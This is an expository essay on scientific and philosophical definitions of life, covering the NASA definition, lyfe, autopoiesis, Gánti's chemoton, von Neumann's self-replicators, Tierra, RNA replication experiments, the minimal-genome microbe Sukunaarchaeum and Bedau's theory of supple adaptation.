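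In his *Q&A*, Benner uses this view to answer the objection that the definition describes only life on Earth. Science fiction writers have imagined beings made of pure energy and beings that never evolved. If we met such beings and they talked to us, he says, we would immediately revise the definition to include them. We don't revise it now because we don't believe they could exist. The definition reflects our belief that anything with the attributes of life would be chemical and a product of Darwinian evolution.

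Under Benner's defence, an imaginary counterexample need not trouble a working scientist unless the critic shows that the imagined organism is possible. Joyce similarly says he has never heard a credible proposal for how something other than Darwinian evolution could do the same job.

But this defence has two problems. If the definition rests on a belief that all life evolves, it cannot also be evidence for that belief, which comes from studying one family of organisms on one planet. And if we would recognise the talking energy beings as alive before revising the definition, we must be using some other standard. Benner's phrase "the attributes of life" seems to refer to that standard, but the definition does not specify those attributes. The philosopher Carol Cleland goes further, objecting that even a working definition may lead researchers to overlook unfamiliar life.

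### What the definition has guided

The definition has had more influence on research into the origin of life than on the choice of planets to study. Szostak calls it "perfectly adequate" for work on the origin of life. *On the Free Energy That Drove Primordial Anabolism* (2009) reports that he regards the origin of life and the origin of Darwinian evolution as essentially the same event. Researchers who agree have the definite goal of finding out how the first molecules capable of heredity and selection appeared. Benner's field has a similar goal. In *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (Benner, 2021), he describes laboratory work in Florida and Texas, supported by the US National Science Foundation, to create cell-based chemical systems that can evolve using genetic molecules different from ordinary DNA.

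The same goal can lead researchers to neglect other problems. Shirt-Ediss (2016) argues in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* that an evolutionary conception of life dominates research on protocells, the simple compartments that may have preceded cells. He thinks it encourages researchers to treat a cell as a set of self-copying molecules in a bag. A real cell has to control what crosses its membrane, cope with water flowing in, and distribute energy. Parts developed separately are unlikely to work together once combined. Joyce concedes that the definition may for a while have sharpened the rivalry between scientists who think genetics came first and those who think metabolism did.

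The search for distant inhabited planets has mostly relied on a simpler idea. *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework* (Apai, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reports that set the search's strategy. In 2008, a US task force on planets around other stars assumed that life is carbon-based and needs liquid water at least some of the time. It acknowledged other possibilities but thought the search had to start somewhere. Astronomers can estimate whether a planet is warm enough for liquid water, but have no comparable way to estimate whether anything on it evolves.

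### "Lyfe" and other proposals since 2020

Bartlett and Wong think the NASA definition is too narrow for a search of the universe. They ask what we should say about a self-sustaining chemical system that evolves in a non-Darwinian way, and find that the definition gives no clear answer as to whether it is unfamiliar life or not life at all. Their solution is a new word, "lyfe", which they pronounce "loif". They reserve "life" for the kind found on Earth, with its particular chemistry, and define lyfe as anything that carries out four processes:

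- *Dissipation*: it uses up a source of energy to keep itself organised.
- *Autocatalysis*: its size or numbers can grow exponentially in ideal conditions.
- *Homeostasis*: it keeps important internal conditions within limits.
- *Learning*: it records information about itself and its surroundings, and acts on it in ways that help it survive or multiply.

Darwinian evolution counts as one kind of learning, alongside learning in brains and in the networks that regulate genes. A system that adapted by some other means could therefore be lyfe, and it would not have to be chemical. Bartlett and Wong call anything with only some of the four processes "sublyfe". Fire dissipates energy and grows, but it does not learn or fully regulate itself. An artificial neural network is a program that dissipates energy and learns from examples. A "smart" thermostat that learns a household's habits has every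 process except autocatalysis, since it cannot replicate.

Like Joyce, Bartlett and Wong apply their definition to whole systems. An isolated virus carries out none of the four processes, but viruses together with their hosts and surroundings may carry out all of them. Bartlett and Wong conclude that whether a virus or a mule is alive is irrelevant. This avoids the mule objection, but again leaves no way to distinguish a living mule from a dead one.

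The proposal's main weakness is that some of its conditions are too easy to satisfy. Bartlett and Wong count a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum that comes to rest, as homeostatic because it returns to its equilibrium position. They even count a gas at equilibrium, though they admit this is debatable. An evolving computer program dissipates energy, multiplies and learns, so with such a loose standard of homeostasis it could easily qualify as lyfe. A critic of strong artificial life would take that as a reason to reject the definition. Bartlett and Wong also acknowledge that the four processes come from observing life on Earth, so the definition still relies on a single example. Finally, not all four processes are easier to detect than evolution. Bartlett and Wong concede that observations of a distant planet would probably have to continue for a very long time to reveal autocatalysis.

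Lyfe had not replaced the NASA definition by 2025. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* still calls the NASA definition "oft-quoted", and Apai and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of life. *Reflections on Keywords* (2025) returns to something like a list. It recommends describing life by the capabilities it requires, so that chemists can look for the functions that drove the first living systems without committing to one concept of life.

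Apai and colleagues chose to work without a general definition of life. Their group, which met from 2020 to 2023, concluded that a universal definition of a habitable planet would require a universal definition of life. They therefore combine a model of the conditions in a particular place with a model of the conditions a particular metabolism can tolerate, and calculate the probability that the two are compatible. They have tried this on the Martian subsurface and the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. Steward Observatory's *Astrobiologists Still Need A Viable Definition Of Life* (2025), an interview with Apai, presents the lack of a definition as an urgent problem, but the group's method can help decide where to look first using only a metabolism that can be described. The method will not help with a discovery that matches none of the metabolisms in the model, which is the case where astrobiologists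 most wanted a definition.

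## Definitions by metabolism and definitions by replication

The scientists in the rivalry Joyce mentioned disagree about whether genes or metabolism came first on the early Earth. A separate dispute is about whether something is alive because it maintains itself or because it copies itself. People use the labels "metabolism-first" and "replication-first" in both disputes, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

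### What life is and what came first

In the historical dispute, the replication-first view is that life began with molecules that copied themselves, probably RNA, and acquired a metabolism later. The metabolism-first view is that it began with networks of chemical reactions that kept one another going, and that genes came later.

Either definition of life is compatible with either view of whether metabolism or replication came first. Someone who defines life by evolution can believe that a network of reactions existed long before anything evolved, and will call that network prebiotic chemistry. Likewise, someone who defines life by metabolism can believe that RNA came first, and will say that it was not alive until it had a metabolism.

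Shirt-Ediss describes how researchers' conceptions of life influence which experiments they run and how they interpret the results. Those who see life "across time" ask how molecules began to replicate, compete and become more complex. Those who see it "in time" ask how a chemical compartment began to keep itself far from equilibrium, where its reactions would produce no net change. He prefers the second approach.

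A definition can reasonably guide research in this way, but it isn't evidence about history. Suppose someone argues that life is whatever evolves, that evolution requires replication, and that life therefore began with replicators. It follows that the first living thing could replicate, but not that replication came before metabolism, because the definition only determines which stage we call the start of life. Szostak's view that life and Darwinian evolution began together has the same limit. So does Shirt-Ediss's remark that, since the cell is the simplest thing everyone agrees is alive, the question of how life originated amounts to how the first cells did. Each view specifies an event to explain, but chemists still have to find out what preceded it.

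It is also a mistake to infer the definition of life from its history. Paper existed before printed books, but paper is not what makes something a book. If metabolism came first, it could likewise have been a precondition for life without being what makes something alive.

Experiments can provide evidence about whether metabolism or replication came first, even without a definition of life. If networks of reactions cannot improve by natural selection until they have genes, then anyone who thinks metabolism came first has to explain how such networks became complicated enough to produce genes.

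### Autopoiesis

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave a metabolic account of life in 1944. Rennard reports that Schrödinger thought organisms were remarkable because they avoid decaying into equilibrium, which they do by eating, drinking and breathing. But a candle flame also stays out of equilibrium for as long as it has fuel.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a stricter condition, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components continually regenerate the network through their interactions and form the boundary that makes the system a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the fatty molecules that form the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes concentrated enough to work.

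A flame fails the test of autopoiesis because it does not make its own wax or wick. A crystal fails because it only adds molecules that already exist. A mule and a rabbit without a mate both pass, since autopoiesis does not require offspring. A virus particle outside a cell fails because it produces nothing.

Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis "in the physical space" is necessary and sufficient for life. According to Rennard, they specified physical space so that the system would need a metabolism. Otherwise a human society, which also keeps regenerating itself, might count as alive.

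Rennard objects that some inert things are autopoietic even in physical space, such as Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. This counterexample is weak because the currents maintain a pattern of flow but do not produce the liquid's molecules, so on a strict reading they, like flames, are not autopoietic. His stronger objection is that autopoiesis has no halfway stage, because a network either regenerates itself or does not, whereas most biologists think life emerged gradually. A defender could reply that the chemistry leading up to autopoiesis was gradual even if the last step was not. But then systems just short of that step would count as lifeless although they had almost everything a living cell has.

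Researchers who accept the definition can ask how the first autopoietic system appeared. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* explores this question using the glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid of a simple computer game called the Game of Life. The study calculates how gliders arise, multiply and become extinct. It treats the glider as a toy model for developing mathematical tools, not as a model of real chemistry.

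### The 1974 simulation and its missing rule

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the definition with a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. It takes place on a grid where particles move at random. There are three types: substrate, which is the raw material; a catalyst; and links, which are the pieces of a membrane. The particles react in three ways:

1. *Production.* When two substrate particles are next to the catalyst, they combine into one link.
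2. *Bonding.* A link can bond with up to two neighbouring links, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
3. *Decay.* Any link may break down at random into two substrate particles.

The simulation begins with a catalyst surrounded by substrate. The catalyst turns nearby substrate into links, which bond into chains and eventually form a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and loose links cannot, so the catalyst keeps making links that stay inside. When a link in the ring decays, one of these loose links drifts into the gap and bonds with the broken ends, so the ring survives as its links are replaced.

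The catalyst is an exception, because nothing in the simulation makes it. The 1974 paper's checklist for recognising an autopoietic system permits this if the component is a permanent and necessary participant in producing the others. That is generous, since a real cell has to make its enzymes too.

More than twenty years later, Barry McMullin, an artificial life researcher, tried to reprogram the simulation from its published description. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between that description and the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) traced the problem to a rule that the 1974 paper had not mentioned. They found the rule only by studying unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

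McMullin and Varela called the rule "chain-based bond inhibition". It stops loose links from bonding with each other near an existing chain. Without it, the links inside the ring soon join into chains. These fill the interior and do not move, so when the ring breaks there are no loose links to repair it. When the two included the rule, rings formed spontaneously and persisted.

Their finding undermines the simulation as evidence that production, bonding and decay are enough to produce autopoiesis. It does not refute the definition, which does not specify which reactions are enough. Self-repair also depended on the repair material staying unused until the membrane needed it, which a programmer had arranged. For two decades, readers of the original paper could not have known this.

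Even the corrected simulation is not alive by Maturana and Varela's standard, because its ring exists on a grid and not in physical space. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, accepted chemical autopoiesis in physical space as the criterion for life and applied it to computer programs. A supporter of strong artificial life will ask why physical space should matter. Bich and Arnellos give a partial answer in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, where they say that autopoiesis requires intrinsically unstable components. A cell's proteins break down on their own, so the cell must keep making them or die. In the simulation, the programmer chose the rate of decay, and if it were set to zero, the ring would last forever without repairing itself.

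### Gánti's chemoton

The Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti developed another metabolic model at about the same time, which he called the chemoton. Where Maturana and Varela described an organisation in general terms, Gánti designed a specific set of chemical reactions. The chemoton has three parts:

- *A metabolic cycle*, which takes in nutrients, gives off waste, and ends each turn with twice as many of its own molecules as it started with. It also makes the raw materials for the other two parts.
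- *A template*, a chain molecule that the system copies from these raw materials.
- *A membrane*, which encloses everything and grows as new molecules join it.

The parts depend on one another. Copying the template releases a by-product that the membrane's raw material has to react with before it can join the membrane. The membrane therefore can't grow faster than the template copies itself, and the template can't copy itself until the cycle has made enough raw material for the copy.

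This coordination also causes the chemoton to divide. By the time its contents have doubled, so has the area of its membrane. A sphere with twice the surface area has about 2.8 times the volume (2√2), so the doubled contents are too small to fill the membrane as one sphere, but they exactly fill two spheres of the original size. In Gánti's model, the membrane pinches in the middle and divides.

Real compartments may be harder to coordinate. Shirt-Ediss modelled early protocells whose membranes let water through, and found that water flow could strongly affect the chemistry inside. When water enters or leaves, the volume changes, and so does the concentration of every substance. This links all the reactions, even those that share no chemicals.

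Gánti's criteria for life deal with the mule more directly than Joyce's appeal to populations does. Gánti separated "real" criteria, which every living individual must meet at all times, from "potential" criteria, which living things in general must meet for life to continue. The real criteria are unity, metabolism, stability, a subsystem that carries information, and control of the system's processes. The potential criteria include growth, reproduction and the capacity to evolve. A mule meets every real criterion, so it counts as alive even though it is sterile.

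The chemoton is thus a metabolic model that includes replication, but its template carries very little information. In Gánti's basic version, all the template's units are identical, so only its length can vary, and the length affects how quickly the system divides. Gánti showed how copying could be part of a metabolism, but he didn't show how the copies could come to store instructions.

### Boden's three senses of metabolism

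Whether a computer program can have a metabolism depends on the meaning of the word, as the dispute over Farmer and Belin's list showed. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1999) distinguished three senses in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*

In the weakest sense, having a metabolism means using energy. Computer programs use energy because they run on electricity, but everything else that happens uses energy too, so this sense is useless for separating the living from the non-living.

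The intermediate sense requires an individual to have its own supply of energy and use it for its own activities. A robot that recharges its battery and conserves power when it runs low could meet this condition. Boden thought creatures inside a computer could not. Some programs give each simulated animal a number representing its energy and reduce it when the animal moves. But the number is not energy, and the animal has no share of the computer's electricity to conserve or use.

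An organism metabolizes in the strongest sense if it uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body through many interlocking chemical processes. This definition excludes robots, because manufacturers build their bodies. It also excludes creatures simulated in software, because they have no bodies, or at least none that they build themselves.

A defender of strong artificial life could reply that a program does have a body, the part of the computer's memory it occupies. A program in Tierra even builds such bodies when it copies itself, but it does not maintain them. The usual type of memory chip loses its contents in a fraction of a second unless the hardware keeps renewing the electrical charges, and the hardware does this for every program in the same way. If the organism is the spidery object of metal and silicon that Olson described, the computer alone maintains it.

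The earlier table gave the candle flame a full point for metabolism and the program half a point. Both scores are too high if metabolism is meant in Boden's strongest sense, because neither the flame nor the program has one. Her conclusion about software holds only if life requires this kind of metabolism, which people who define life by replication do not accept.

### The Viking test for metabolism

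In 1976 NASA used a metabolic definition of life in an experiment on Mars. Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat ran the experiment, called labelled release, on both Viking landers. Each lander put about half a cubic centimetre of soil in a chamber and added a little water containing simple nutrients made with radioactive carbon. If microbes consumed the nutrients and gave off gas, a detector would register radioactivity above the soil.

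Both landers detected the gas. As a control, they heated another sample to 160 °C for three hours, which should kill any microbes, and the heated soil produced almost no gas. The scientists had agreed in advance that this combination of results would count as positive.

Most of them still concluded that the test had not found life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the result was inconsistent with the landers' other experiments. One instrument looked for organic compounds, the carbon-based molecules that make up organisms on Earth, and found none that seemed to come from Mars. A second dose of nutrients should also have produced another surge of gas if microbes were growing, but it did not. Reactive chemicals in the soil could have broken down the nutrients, and heating could have destroyed those chemicals. The evidence became less clear in 2008, when the Phoenix lander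 found perchlorate, a salt that can destroy organic compounds when an instrument heats the soil. Levin maintained for the rest of his life that the experiment had found microbes.

Levin and Straat's test put a metabolic definition of life into practice, but it detected only the conversion of nutrients into gas, which is metabolism in a loose sense that also covers a burning match. To show metabolism in Boden's strongest sense, they would have needed evidence that something in the soil was using the nutrients to build itself. The test was also restrictive because it could detect only Martian organisms that tolerated water and ate what some microbes on Earth eat.

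### Von Neumann's description and constructor

Definitions by replication have to distinguish an organism's reproduction from the spread of a crystal. Von Neumann's work on self-copying machines in the late 1940s suggests a way to do this. He wanted to know how a machine could build another as complicated as itself, even though factories usually make things simpler than themselves.

Von Neumann gave the machine a written description of itself to copy from. If the machine inspected and copied its own parts instead, it might have to take itself apart, and it would be changing during the inspection. But a written description seems to create an endless regress, because a complete description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on.

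He avoided the regress by using the description in two different ways. The machine has a constructor *A*, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes; a copier *B*, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller *C*, which operates them in turn. If φ(*X*) is the description of a machine *X*, then the complete system is

(*A* + *B* + *C*) + φ(*A* + *B* + *C*).

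The constructor follows the description and builds a new *A* + *B* + *C*. The copier then duplicates the description, so the description does not have to describe itself. The controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which completes the offspring.

This design also allows evolution. If the description includes an additional device *D*, the offspring and its descendants will have a *D*. If a copying error changes the description of *D*, they inherit the change. Damage to the parent's own *D* does not change the description, so the offspring does not inherit it.

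Cells turned out to work the same way. They read DNA to make proteins and also copy it without interpreting it. Von Neumann described this arrangement before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, which is good evidence that thinking about machines can teach us something about organisms. Crystals and prions lack this separation. A crystal has no description apart from the pattern itself, and a prion passes on its own shape.

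### Parasites in Tierra

The programs in Tierra replicate without a metabolism of the kind Boden described. The ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra around 1990. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions, which found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there. Random errors changed some copies. When memory was nearly full, the system deleted old programs and those that had made many errors. Rennard explains that instructions represent matter, processor time represents energy, and memory represents space.

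Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Ray called them parasites because they could not reproduce without a host. They were shorter, so they reproduced faster, and they spread until they ran short of hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others exploited the parasites by taking over their processor time when the parasites ran the hosts' instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers had not expected parasites to evolve.

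The parasites are as alive as their hosts if life requires only reproduction with variation, but not if a living thing must copy itself unaided. Under that stricter definition, their hosts may not qualify either. In von Neumann's terms, a Tierra program is a description, and most of the constructor is the processor, which no program describes or builds. A bacterium's DNA, by contrast, includes instructions for making ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. The parasite and its host therefore both rely on something essential that they don't supply themselves, and they differ only in how much they rely on.

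### RNA that copies RNA

*Self-Sustained Replication of an RNA Enzyme* (Tracey Lincoln and Joyce, 2009) describes the system of RNA enzymes that Joyce declined to call alive. The system replicates in a test tube, without a programmer or a processor. Its two enzymes make each other without any proteins. The first joins two pieces of RNA to form the second, and the second joins two different pieces to form the first.

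Given enough pieces, the enzymes doubled in number about once an hour. Lincoln and Joyce then tested whether they could evolve. They mixed 12 pairs of enzymes with different sequences and added the pieces for making them. The enzymes sometimes joined pieces from different pairs, which could produce 132 new combinations. Every few hours the experimenters diluted the mixture about twentyfold and added fresh pieces. After 20 rounds over 100 hours, the enzymes had multiplied more than 10²⁵-fold in total, and new combinations had largely displaced the original ones.

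This is natural selection among molecules, but with few possibilities to select from. The experimenters made the pieces, so the enzymes could produce at most 144 combinations. If a 50-letter strand of RNA could copy itself letter by letter, it would have 4⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰, because each position can hold any of four letters. The small number of combinations helps explain why the system had not evolved any new functions.

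Lincoln and Joyce's system also had almost no metabolism. The enzymes joined pieces but could not make them, and they had no compartment. The experiment thus separated heredity from most other properties of life. This counts somewhat against the idea that these properties cluster because each tends to produce the others, since the system had heredity and selection but did not acquire a metabolism. However, a hundred hours is a very short time, and the experiment gave the system nothing from which to build one.

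### Whether a metabolism can evolve

Doron Lancet's group at the Weizmann Institute proposed, using a computer model of droplets, that a metabolism could evolve before it had anything like RNA. Each droplet is a mixture of several types of molecule, and the presence of one type makes it easier or harder for others to join. A droplet grows to a maximum size and then splits at random. If the two halves have roughly the same proportions of each type as the parent, the droplets have a form of heredity that doesn't need a template.

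Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos (2010) tested the proposal in *Lack of Evolvability in Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks*. They gave droplets with a chosen composition a growth advantage and checked whether that composition became more common, as it should under natural selection. It hardly did, because droplets passed on their composition too inaccurately for selection to preserve the fitter compositions. The population stayed close to the mixture that the model's equations would have produced without the growth advantage.

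A rule from the chemist Manfred Eigen explains the difficulty. Suppose a favoured type grows σ times as fast as its competitors, and a fraction *Q* of its offspring are the same type. It can persist only if *Q*σ is greater than 1. If only a fifth of its offspring are the same type, it has to grow more than five times as fast as its competitors to persist.

Omer Markovitch and Lancet disputed this result in *Excess Mutual Catalysis Is Required for Effective Evolvability* (2012). They pointed out that the test had used a single network and a few target compositions that were unstable to begin with. They simulated many networks and selected for compositions that a network tended to maintain. A large share of the networks then responded to selection, especially those in which molecules mostly helped other types rather than their own. This weakens the general claim that such droplets cannot evolve,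 though selection can still choose only among the few stable compositions a network already has.

Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos returned to the problem in *Evolution before Genes* (2012), with Chrisantha Fernando and Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman had originated the theory that large sets of molecules could collectively reproduce by speeding up one another's formation. The team could not confirm earlier claims that such sets evolve by themselves, but found conditions under which a limited form of evolution is possible.

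The conditions involve what they call cores, which are loops of reactions that produce more of their own molecules. A core also supports side reactions that affect how well the whole compartment grows. A rare chemical accident can start a new core, and a compartment can lose a core when it divides. The presence or absence of a core is therefore heritable, and compartments with better combinations of cores can outgrow the others. With ten possible cores, a compartment could have any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That is more than Lincoln and Joyce's enzymes could produce, but far fewer than the possible sequences of a strand of RNA.

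These results are mainly evidence about the early history of life. They make it harder to believe that a metabolism without templates evolved very far, though they identify a way it might have evolved a little. They do not show that life should be defined by replication, because someone who defines it by autopoiesis can accept all of these simulations and still say that the droplets and compartments would be alive if they maintained themselves, whether or not they evolved.

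### Requiring both

A third option is to require both self-maintenance and evolution. In *A Universal Definition of Life* (2004), Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, Juli Peretó and Alvaro Moreno define a living being as "any autonomous system with open-ended evolutionary capacities". They call a system autonomous if it builds and maintains itself far from equilibrium, using reactions that release energy to drive those that need it. They call its evolutionary capacities open-ended if it can reproduce its organisation in an unlimited variety of forms, with no fixed upper limit on complexity. Some researchers also treat autonomy as the basis of agency.

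They infer that any such system needs a boundary that controls what passes through it, a way of storing and transferring energy, and two interdependent types of large molecule. One type does the building, as proteins do, and the other stores information, as DNA does.

This definition explains why each half seemed insufficient. A flame has neither autonomy nor heredity, Lincoln and Joyce's RNA evolves without maintaining itself, and a self-maintaining droplet might never evolve far. Viruses and the programs in Tierra are not autonomous. But the definition also excludes everything that either half excludes. Mules are a problem again, and to include them the definition has to count the capacities of their cells or of the lineages that produced them. It also classifies every stage leading to the first full cell as lifeless.

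A combined definition would be less like a short list if one half helped explain the other. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, try to connect the two with a mathematical model intended to capture autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation. They argue that evolution can be open-ended when a system has "semantic closure", meaning that its symbols help construct the machinery that interprets them. DNA has semantic closure because it codes for the proteins that read it. The constructor in von Neumann's machine has it too, because the description it reads also describes the constructor. On this account, a system that builds its own interpreter can change what its descriptions mean as well as what they contain, whereas a Tierra program can change only its contents because the processor always interprets them the same way.

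### Sukunaarchaeum, a cell with almost no metabolism

A microbe that biologists reported in 2025 separates metabolism from replication more completely than any previously known cell. Takuro Nakayama's team at the University of Tsukuba was studying *Citharistes regius*, a single-celled plankton that carries bacteria in an outer pouch. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), the researchers sequenced all the DNA associated with one such cell and found a small loop that belonged to neither the plankton nor its bacteria. They suspected an error, but several sequencing methods and computer programs gave the same result.

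The loop was the genome of an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles bacteria but has a separate ancestry. Researchers named the organism *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*. Its genome has 238,000 base pairs, the units of DNA, which makes it less than half the size of the smallest archaeal genome previously known. It has 189 genes that code for proteins, according to Europa Press's *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes* ("Researchers discover a microorganism with only 189 genes"). The original preprint, *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile is a novel archaeon with an unprecedentedly small genome* (2025), placed it on its own branch of the archaea, one that split off early in their evolution.

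More than half of the *Sukunaarchaeum* genome consists of the genes needed for replication. The organism lacks almost all the genes for making nutrients and obtaining energy, so it must get its materials from a host. Because it seems to have nothing to offer in return, the researchers think it may be a parasite.

Some viruses have genomes ten times as large as that of *Sukunaarchaeum*, so genome size does not separate it from viruses. Nakayama told Quanta that the fundamental difference is that *Sukunaarchaeum* has its own ribosomes, while viruses must use their host's. In von Neumann's terms, a virus carries a description and uses its host's constructor, whereas *Sukunaarchaeum* has the description, the copier and at least the core of the constructor, and takes materials and energy from its host.

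The insect-dwelling bacterium *Carsonella ruddii* has nearly the opposite combination. Its genome is even smaller, at about 159,000 base pairs, and it retains genes for making nutrients that its host needs, but it has lost much of the ability to reproduce on its own. *Carsonella* therefore fits a definition by metabolism better than *Sukunaarchaeum* does and a definition by replication less well, yet biologists call both of them cells.

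Members of the team that described *Sukunaarchaeum* have emphasised different definitions. Nakayama told Quanta that metabolism is a key part of how people often define life, and that the discovery challenges this. Thorsten Allers, a molecular biologist at the University of Nottingham and a co-author of the final paper (*Current Biology*, October 2026), thinks the key to defining life is whether something can replicate itself autonomously (Cockerill, 2026, *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record*). By that standard, he regards *Sukunaarchaeum* as close to the minimum for an independent cell. But "autonomously" is as ambiguous as "self-sustaining" was in the NASA definition. *Sukunaarchaeum* has its own machinery for copying itself, but it could not do so without supplies from another organism.

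Whether *Sukunaarchaeum* has a metabolism also depends partly on the definition. It assembles its own proteins, which uses energy and builds its body, so it does some of what Boden's strongest sense requires. But it apparently cannot make the ingredients or release the energy. Christophe Malaterre and Jean-François Chartier (2019) analysed 30,000 biology articles to see how researchers describe life, and grouped protein synthesis with metabolism under the heading of matter and energy. On that classification, *Sukunaarchaeum* has lost most of its metabolism but kept an important part. Autopoiesis, as an all-or-nothing condition, handles the case badly, because the cell regenerates some of its components and takes others from its host.

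All of this depends on what the genes do, and nobody has yet seen the organism or identified its host. About a quarter of the genome codes for large membrane proteins whose function is unknown. Puri López-García, a microbial ecologist who was not involved in the research, told Quanta that some of the unfamiliar genes might be metabolic genes that have changed too much to recognise. She considers this a slim possibility, but if it is true, *Sukunaarchaeum* is less extreme than it appears.

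## Life as supple adaptation

The philosopher Mark Bedau's theory of life starts from a whole evolving system, such as a population or the biosphere, whereas definitions by metabolism and by replication start from what a single cell or molecule does. In his theory, an evolving system is alive because of "supple adaptation", a process that keeps producing new adaptive responses to unpredictable change. Bedau proposed the theory in 1996 and defended it in a second paper two years later. He and the physicist Norman Packard also developed statistics for measuring adaptation, which researchers have applied to fossils and computer programs.

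### What "supple" adds to adaptation

A thermostat adapts to the temperature of a room, but it can only switch the heating on or off. Bedau calls this rigid adaptation. Adaptation is supple if the system keeps finding significantly new kinds of response to significantly new kinds of problem, including problems it could not have prepared for. *Four Puzzles about Life* (Bedau, 1998) gives the example of an evolutionary arms race. Faster prey, for example, lead to faster predators, which then give the prey a new problem.

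Natural selection is not sufficient for supple adaptation. Genetic algorithms, for example, are programs that use selection to improve solutions to a fixed problem, such as the layout of a circuit. The solutions get better for a while and then stop changing. Bedau thinks selection is not necessary either, because learning might produce the continual novelty of supple adaptation.

Selection keeps producing new adaptations only if the problems organisms face keep changing. Weather and geology can change these problems, but so can other organisms. When one species evolves a new behaviour, it alters the environment of its neighbours. They adapt in turn, which alters the environment of the first species. New problems can therefore keep arising even if nothing outside the system changes.

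Bedau requires a system to actually adapt, while the NASA definition requires only that it be capable of evolving. A population that could evolve but never did would meet the NASA definition but not his. He allows pauses of any length, provided new adaptations eventually follow.

The responses also have to be appropriate, which Bedau explains in terms of the system's own goals of surviving and flourishing. If a clam's shell cracks, repairing the shell is appropriate, while oozing out through the crack is not. Water running downhill adjusts to the landscape, but it has no goal that this serves. A thermostat serves only the goals of the people who installed it. Bedau admits that the idea that a system can have its own goals is controversial, and his theory has to rely on the notion of purpose that Farmer and Belin avoided.

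### Why organisms come second

Bedau defines something as alive if it is a system undergoing supple adaptation, or if such a system explains it "in the right way". Evolving populations, ecosystems and the biosphere are alive in the first sense, which he calls primary. Organisms, hearts and cells are alive in a secondary sense, because an evolving system produced and sustains them.

Bedau does not say exactly which explanations count as the right ones. Producing and sustaining something cannot be enough to make it alive, since spiders do that for their webs, beavers for their dams and people for their cars. He leaves this gap for later science to fill. He aimed to propose only the general form of a definition.

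One objection is that populations are the wrong sort of thing to call "alive", since our clearest examples of life are individual organisms. Bedau replies that his aim is to explain life, and that facts about populations can explain facts about organisms. He wants to treat life as physicists treat matter, which they try to explain without worrying whether the result fits the everyday meaning of "matter". If the best explanation of life conflicts with our usual examples, he would give up the examples.

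On this view, to refute a theory of life, a critic has to show that the facts its explanation depends on are false, or that another theory explains living things better. Finding a case that the theory classifies oddly is not enough, because our intuitions about the case may be wrong.

Bedau tries to explain features of life listed by the biologist Ernst Mayr, including complex adaptive organisation, a unique set of large molecules, unique individuals, evolved genetic programs, common descent and unpredictability. Supple adaptation by natural selection would produce complex organisms related by descent. Its random variation would make individuals unique and their evolution hard to predict. Chance events early in the process could become fixed, which would explain why all organisms use the same unusual molecules.

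These explanations are reasonable, but Mayr's list favours them. Three of its eight items already mention evolution or descent, and none mentions metabolism. Someone who started from Koshland's pillars, which include compartments and regeneration, might find that autopoiesis explains more. Bedau argues that any physical system needs a metabolism to avoid decaying before it can adapt. That makes metabolism a precondition of supple adaptation, but it doesn't mean that supple adaptation explains metabolism. So judging theories by what they explain still requires choosing a list, because people have to agree on which facts a theory of life should explain.

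### The four puzzles

Bedau's second test for a theory of life is whether it can solve four long-standing puzzles and account for why people find them puzzling.

The first question is how life at different levels is related. Biologists describe cells, tissues, organs, organ systems, organisms, populations, communities and ecosystems, and many of these seem to be alive. Bedau answers that the evolving systems at the upper levels have primary life, and that organisms and their parts derive their life from those systems. It is harder to explain why nature has so many levels. If open-ended evolution tends to increase the complexity of its most complex products, we should expect hierarchies, but Bedau says there is no compelling evidence for or against such a tendency.

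Whether life is a matter of degree depends on whether it is primary or secondary. Primary life comes in degrees because a system can undergo more or less supple adaptation, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. An organism either has the right connection to an evolving system or does not, so secondary life is usually all or nothing, and a flea is as alive as a cow. Viruses, frozen sperm and dormant spores are borderline because their connection is unusual. A virus depends on other organisms to reproduce, for example, and a frozen sperm has dropped out of the process until someone thaws it. Explaining why people hesitate over these cases is one of the theory's better results.

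The third puzzle is whether life depends on what things are made of or how they are organised. For Bedau, supple adaptation is a process that many materials could carry out, so he accepts the strong claim about artificial life and sees no reason why a computer could not host real life. He adds that no fixed procedure could be supple, because rules written in advance will eventually fail to cover some situation. However, a program can apply fixed rules to individual creatures while the population's responses keep changing, just as the laws of chemistry stay the same while species evolve.

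The last puzzle is whether life and mind are connected. Minds, like living things, cope with an open-ended range of situations, and every attempt to write down rules for intelligent behaviour runs into exceptions. Bedau concludes that life and mind are both forms of supple adaptation, a view he compares to Aristotle's. He argues that philosophers now rarely ask about the connection because Descartes treated bodies as machines and minds as conscious substances, without considering the processes that produce either.

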